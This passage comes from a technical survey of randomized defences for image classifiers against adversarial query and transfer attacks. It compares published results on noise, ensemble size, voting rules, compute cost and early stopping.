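| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.40 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

An attacker can choose the best attack, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Noise alone gives almost no protection by that standard, but adding it to adversarial training raises the lowest figure by about 25 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. This gain applies only to query attacks.

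### More queries or repeated queries

Two recent papers from the same university tested similar defences with different query limits. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed 1,000 queries per picture, and Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, allowed 10,000. Both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 12.75/255. The figures are again the percentages of pictures on which the attack failed:

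| Defence | Square, 1,000 | Square, 10,000 | Bandit, 1,000 | Bandit, 10,000 | SignHunter, 1,000 | SignHunter, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Noise on the input, ν = 0.01 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 58.5 | 53.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| Noise on the logits | 35.9 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 61.2 | 56.9 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 52.7 | 40.2 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 81.2 |

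The networks and test pictures differed, so small differences in the results mean little. Still, ten times as many queries never gained the attacker more than 13 points. Noise also helps more when the perturbation budget is tighter. With a Euclidean budget of 1 and 10,000 queries, Square attack failed on 2.2% of pictures without a defence and on 67.6% with input noise.

Attackers can instead spend queries on repeats. Qin and colleagues held the total at 10,000 and had the attacker average M answers at each point, against noise with ν = 0.02:

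| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 | 35.3 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| SignHunter | 36.7 | 22.4 | 19.1 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 43.1 |
| Bandit | 69.6 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| NES | 48.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |

Repeating queries greatly helped the Square attack, even though it left only a tenth as many steps at M = 10, but it slightly hurt NES on ImageNet, probably because NES already needs many queries for each step.

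None of these papers varied the number of draws the defender averages, but some of their results come close to such a test. When an attacker gets M times as many queries and repeats each one M times, the search sees roughly what it would see if the defender averaged M draws per answer. In that setting, raising M from 1 to 10 lowered the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 34.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square attack for 1,000 steps against input noise with ν = 0.01. The attack failed on 43.2% of pictures with single queries, 22.6% with five repeats and 17.3% with ten. (The first figure is much higher than the 19.5% that Javeri and colleagues found with the same noise and number of queries, so it is safer to compare only within this test.)

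These numbers probably don't capture the whole effect, because a query attack also involves many retries. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the observed margin is negative, so a chance error can end the search early. Averaging on the defender's side would remove most of these errors but also make the search easier, so it could help or hurt the defence overall.

### Choosing a label and reporting a score

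A service can avoid the conflict by treating the label and the scores differently. Dashtbani and colleagues proposed the random scaling in the table above, which multiplies all logits by the same random positive number, for example between 0.5 and 10. The scores change with every query but the top class doesn't, so retrying doesn't help an attacker. A defender could average many draws to choose the label and then randomly scale the returned scores, though nobody seems to have tested that combination. It would make the returned probabilities less reliable for ordinary users, and it would not hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

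Attackers who see only the predicted label normally need far more queries than those who also see the scores. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding noise to a network's hidden layers helps against both kinds of attack. But the noise can also change the predicted label from one query to the next, which makes it worthwhile for an attacker to retry the same input.

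Attackers can adapt to a defence that distorts the scores by a fixed rule. AAA, an earlier defence, alters the reported margin so that it sometimes rises when the true margin falls. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked it by reversing the direction of the search whenever progress stopped, which raised the success of Square attack on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used much the same method on ImageNet in *Dashed Line Defense* and lowered AAA's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

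### Transfer attacks on random defences

An attacker can also develop the attack mostly offline, using a substitute network. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tested nine defences this way in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). In their stronger version, the attacker has some or all of the training images, labels them by querying the defence and trains a substitute on those labels. They left out pure query attacks, partly because earlier work had found that a little randomness was enough to stop them.

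Two of the nine defences, BaRT and the distribution classifier, apply randomly chosen transformations to the picture. On CIFAR-10, BaRT did no better than an undefended network when the attacker had three quarters of the training pictures or fewer. When the attacker had all of them, it beat that network by at least 12 percentage points, but with ten transformations its clean accuracy was only about 48%. It did better on Fashion-MNIST, where a version with six transformations gained more than 25 points but lost 15 points of clean accuracy. The distribution classifier, which replaces averaging with a second classifier trained on the softmax outputs, was not significantly better than no defence on either dataset. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the original network's convolution layers unchanged, so attacks on a similar network also work on it.

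These tests did not vary the ensemble size either. In other tests, transfer attacks were more effective than white-box attacks against both the sparse encoder and the oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing hinders attackers who can make few queries or know little about the transformations. They add that such attackers may still work out the preprocessing from the model's answers and then average over it on their own computers, unless the defender keeps changing the range of possible transformations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers can often guess a malware detector's preprocessing because only a few kinds are common, and proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before classification.

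### Which attacker a deployment faces

Retries matter most where an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one success, as with spam filters, upload filters and malware scanners. These systems usually need to return only a decision, so averaging gives the attacker little extra information. The defender should measure how often a borderline input passes at least once in many attempts, since a system that is accurate on a single attempt can still fail over many.

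Query-based search matters most for a public interface that returns class probabilities. Using a single randomly drawn encoder for each answer makes the answer less informative, but this protection weakens if the attacker can repeat queries. Returning only labels, or less precise scores, removes information without adding random errors to the predictions. If the attacker has a copy of the whole system, as with software on a phone, they can query it almost without limit, and the white-box results are a better guide.

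Limits on queries help in both cases. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes defences that reject queries similar to earlier ones, and proposes looking for patterns across the whole sequence. Exact retries should be easy to spot, but near-copies are harder. Qin and colleagues warn that an attacker who spaces out the queries forces the defender to store and search a long history.

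## Ensemble size, accuracy and compute

Each draw adds compute for every image, whether or not the image has been attacked. If the defender adds random noise to the input and averages the softmax outputs, ten draws take ten full forward passes, because the noise changes what every layer receives.

Draws are cheaper if the randomness enters late. Let b be the share of one pass's computation that lies between the point where the randomness enters and the point where the defender averages. Everything else runs only once, so the cost in passes is

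cost = (1 − b) + E · b

If noise enters only in the last fifth of the network, b is 0.2 and ten draws require 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 passes. But all draws then share the output of the earlier layers, so a perturbation that corrupts that output affects every draw. Averaging before the end of the network, as Lao and colleagues do, also lowers b.

Sharing computation between draws saves little with the sparse encoder. The defender can do the pattern matching and top-50 selection once, but the random deletion comes right after, so the decoder and classifier have to run again for every draw. Bakiskan and colleagues put the compute for a backward pass through their defence at 5.4 times that of the plain classifier, mainly because the decoder has so many filters. If the ratio is similar for forward passes, ten draws take about 54 times as much compute as one prediction by an adversarially trained network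 of the same type.

### Latency and memory

Waiting time can grow more slowly than the number of passes, since a graphics card can process independent draws as one batch. Lao and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-sized pictures, using an NVIDIA 1080 Ti:

| Shifted copies | Total time (s) | Network time (s) | Peak memory (MB) | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.007 | 158 | 8.51 |
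| 9 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 225 | 18.40 |
| 25 | 0.133 | 0.019 | 384 | 20.01 |
| 49 | 0.158 | 0.028 | 650 | 21.17 |

Shifting and realigning the copies in slow Python loops takes up much of the added time. The network time rises only fourfold for 49 copies, because a GPU that handles one picture at a time has idle capacity. On a busy server, other users' pictures already fill the GPU, so 49 copies would use nearly 49 times as much of its capacity as one.

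Even for an idle card, 0.028 seconds looks too low. A ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiplications per image, so 49 full passes would take about 0.035 seconds at the card's nominal peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. The measurement may have left out part of the computation.

A defender with limited memory can run the draws one at a time and keep only a running total of the class probabilities. Memory use then stays close to that of a single pass, but inference time grows in proportion to E.

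### What extra draws buy

The random error in the averaged margin is s/√E, as in the theory section. If s is 0.4, the error is 0.126 with 10 draws, 0.063 with 40 and 0.032 with 160. Going from 10 to 40 draws therefore quadruples the compute and halves the error.

What that is worth depends on the picture. Under the same normal approximation, if the mean margin μ is positive, the averaged classifier is right 99% of the time once E is at least (2.33 · s/μ)²:

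| Mean margin μ | Draws needed if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 87 |
| 0.02 | about 2,200 |

Most images that averaging can easily correct are right after a few draws, so the gains flatten quickly. In the latency table, the first eight extra copies add 9.9 percentage points to accuracy under attack, and the next 40 add 2.8. Larger shifts may explain part of these gains, and the attack was probably not adaptive. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 25 copies raised accuracy from 93.26% to 93.50%, and 49 copies raised it to 93.64%. There was little to gain because that network had no random encoder whose damage averaging could undo.

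Draws during training take additional compute, but only once. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin and colleagues used four draws per image in the final training run, which made training take about four times as long. Increasing the number of draws to four improved both clean and adversarial accuracy, but using more made no significant difference.

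### Ensemble sizes in use

The studies discussed so far use very different numbers of draws, partly because they use them for different purposes.

| Draws | Study | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bakiskan and colleagues | Normal prediction, best of the sizes from 1 to 10 |
| 20 | Sitawarin and colleagues | Normal prediction |
| 30 | Xie and colleagues | Competition entry |
| 50 | Liu and colleagues | Normal prediction |
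| 128 | Kassis and colleagues | Largest vote in a test of purifiers |
| 150 | Hill and colleagues | Checking that an attack really succeeded |
| 500 | Gao and colleagues | Majority vote for evaluating attacks |
| 100,000 | Cohen and colleagues | Certifying a radius |

Ensembles meant for normal prediction range in size from 10 to 50. Researchers use larger ones to remove random variation from a measurement or to prove a result, and use the extra compute only on a test set.

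### Votes, probabilities or logits

Majority voting, averaging logits and averaging softmax probabilities all use the same forward passes, so the choice between them has almost no effect on compute. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the three rules on their Imagenette defence as the number of draws increased, using clean images and adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Majority voting had poor clean accuracy and averaging logits had poor adversarial accuracy, so they chose averaging softmax probabilities as a good compromise.

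Voting discards each draw's confidence, which matters most in small ensembles. With two draws, the vote is either unanimous or tied, and if the defender breaks ties at random, the expected accuracy equals that of one draw. Averaging the probabilities can instead settle a disagreement in favour of the more confident draw, which is often correct on clean images.

The result for logits fits Olivier and Raj's warning that the draws most affected by an attack can dominate the mean logits. The comparison may also have put logit averaging at a disadvantage. The attack that Sitawarin and colleagues adopted maximises a loss computed from the mean logits, so if they used it here, it targeted logit averaging directly and the other two rules only indirectly.

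The difference can be much smaller for other ensembles. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Averaging probabilities gave 87.6% clean and 49.7% adversarial accuracy, while averaging logits gave 86.4% and 48.7%. They had trained the networks to work well with averaged probabilities, which could explain the gap of about one point.

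### What the attacker pays

For a gradient attack, the cost per picture is

attack cost = steps × restarts × EOT draws × cost per pass

Bakiskan and colleagues used this formula so that attacks on the sparse encoder and on the adversarially trained networks would use similar amounts of compute. They measured compute in backward passes through the plain classifier.

| Target | Steps | Restarts | EOT draws | Cost per pass | Total |
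|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse encoder | 20 | 1 | 40 | 5.4 | 4,320 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |

The attack on the sparse encoder took 3.5 hours on one 1080 Ti for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. That is 1.3 seconds per image, which would not deter many attackers.

The defender has to run every draw on every picture, while attackers need compute only for the pictures they attack. Computing a gradient takes about as much work as three forward passes, so 800 gradients per picture take about as much as 2,400 forward passes. Suppose a service handles a million pictures a day and attackers target 100 of them. The attackers use the equivalent of 240,000 forward passes, while using ten draws instead of one adds 9 million passes for the defender, nearly 38 times as many.

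The attack's compute does not depend on the defender's E, because the attacker can choose any number of draws per step. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a 20-draw defence with ten draws per step. A long attack still samples many draws in total. Over its 20 steps, the attack on the sparse encoder samples 80 times as many draws as the defender averages.

Extra steps can be a better investment than extra draws. The next table shows one of the attacks by Sitawarin and colleagues on their Imagenette defence, which used the linear loss and the modified residual gradients but no momentum:

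| Steps | Draws per step | Gradients per picture | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 80.10 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 66.93 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 62.57 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 59.61 |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 51.68 |

Increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 7 points, and increasing the number of steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by 11. Accuracy was still falling at 8,000 gradients, so a weak result from an attack that uses little compute is poor evidence of what an attacker willing to use more could do.

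A defence can also make each gradient slower to compute. Lao and colleagues, for example, report an eightfold increase in attack time. This is a modest obstacle, since a one-second attack would still take only eight seconds.

### Stopping early

Borderline images need more draws than easy ones, so a fixed E wastes passes on the easy ones. The defender can instead stop sampling once the leading class is clearly ahead.

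The defender can save compute by stopping early without changing the predicted class. Each remaining draw can reduce the gap between two classes' summed probabilities by at most 1, so with a maximum of 40 draws, the defender can stop after k draws if the leading class's total is more than 40 − k ahead of every other class's. If the average lead is 0.9 per draw, this happens after 22 draws, when the total lead is 19.8 and 18 draws remain. Even with a lead of 1 on every draw, the defender needs 21 draws, so this rule always saves less than half of the draws.

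The defender can save more compute by accepting a small risk of error. Suppose the defender runs ten draws, stops if the average margin is above 0.3, and otherwise continues to 40. Suppose also that 80% of pictures are easy, with a mean margin of 0.7, and 20% are hard, with a mean margin of 0.1. With two classes and s = 0.4, nearly all the easy pictures stop after ten draws and about 94% of the hard ones continue.

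| Rule | Average draws | Hard pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 draws for every picture | 40 | 94% |
| 10 draws, then 40 if the lead is 0.3 or less | 15.7 | 94% |
| 16 draws for every picture | 16 | 84% |

The ensemble almost always classifies easy pictures correctly under all three rules. Stopping early uses 61% fewer passes here with almost no loss of accuracy. Dividing the same computation evenly across all pictures would lower accuracy on the hard ones by 10 percentage points. A defender who checks the lead after every draw needs a stricter threshold, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a lead that arose by chance.

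Early stopping does not help when the attack has already given a wrong class a clear lead. It also lets attackers submit pictures near a decision boundary to make the service run the maximum number of draws, so the operator still needs capacity for that case. If the response time depends on the number of draws, attackers can also use it to infer how close the decision was, even if the service returns only a label. Taking the same total time to answer every query prevents this, but gives up the faster responses.

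The largest published reductions in sampling are for certification. Horváth and colleagues reported needing up to 55 times fewer samples when the radius was fixed in advance, partly by sampling adaptively. Certification at a fixed radius is easier to speed up because they start from a very large number of samples and only need to show that the radius holds. The averaged defences discussed earlier use a fixed number of draws for normal predictions, and Lao and colleagues say that deciding how much computation to give each input is an open problem.

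### Spending the compute on a better network

A defender who has enough compute for ten passes could instead run a larger network once or average several networks. Grefenstette and colleagues compared these options in 2018. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, and attacked the networks for 500 steps with two versions of PGD that differ in how they update the image.

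| Defence | Relative size | Accuracy, sign updates | Accuracy, Adam updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, adversarially trained | 1 | 46 | 44 |
| One larger network, adversarially trained | 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2 | 49 | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 2 | 55 | 52 |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2 | 13 | 2 |

Doubling the size of the network gained only 1 to 3 points, as did averaging two separately trained networks. Training the two networks together gained 8 or 9. In joint training, the attack targets the averaged prediction, so the networks learn to compensate for each other's errors. The members of a joint ensemble of four were only 24% to 44% accurate when attacked individually, compared with 49.7% for their averaged prediction. But under a 20-step attack, four networks were no more accurate than two, with 52%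 for both, so here too extra computation stopped helping.

Better training has since gained far more than this. According to Bunzel, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 in July 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, the model from the introduction with 75.28% adversarial accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took an adversarially trained network with 73.71% accuracy and added one operation before each activation function. The operation replaces a feature with its average over the training set if the two are close, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

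The MeanSparse operation has zero gradient wherever it replaces a feature, so some of the 1.57-point gain could come from gradient masking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first. MeanSparse probably modifies this same network. If so, the two rankings differ only in whether they include the added operation.

A WideResNet-94-16 itself takes a lot of compute, since it has 94 layers that are 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Its convolutions add up to about 53 billion multiplications for one CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 0.56 billion for a ResNet-18 and 5.2 billion for a WideResNet-28-10. One pass through the record network therefore takes as much compute as about 95 draws with a ResNet-18 or ten with a WideResNet-28-10.

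For most defenders, the smaller WideResNet probably offers the better trade-off between accuracy and compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists one in ninth place, well above the average ranked model. It is much the same kind of network as the one that kept 44% to 46% accuracy in 2018. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, which adds no compute at prediction time.

Adding a second network can also improve clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of the ranked models in Bunzel's comparison, at 95.23%, which is 1.6 points above the record holder.

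RobustBench does not accept randomised classifiers, so it offers no direct comparison with averages over random draws. Lao and colleagues' deterministic averaging gives some idea of whether a defender can combine averaging with adversarial training. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.81% to 54.02% for a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES, and from 44.27% to 50.72% for a ResNet-18 trained with MART. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gains were 2.7 and 5.2 points. None of these attacks took the shifts into account, and the networks were far less robust than the current leaders. On the record network, even nine full passes would need about 480 billion multiplications per image.
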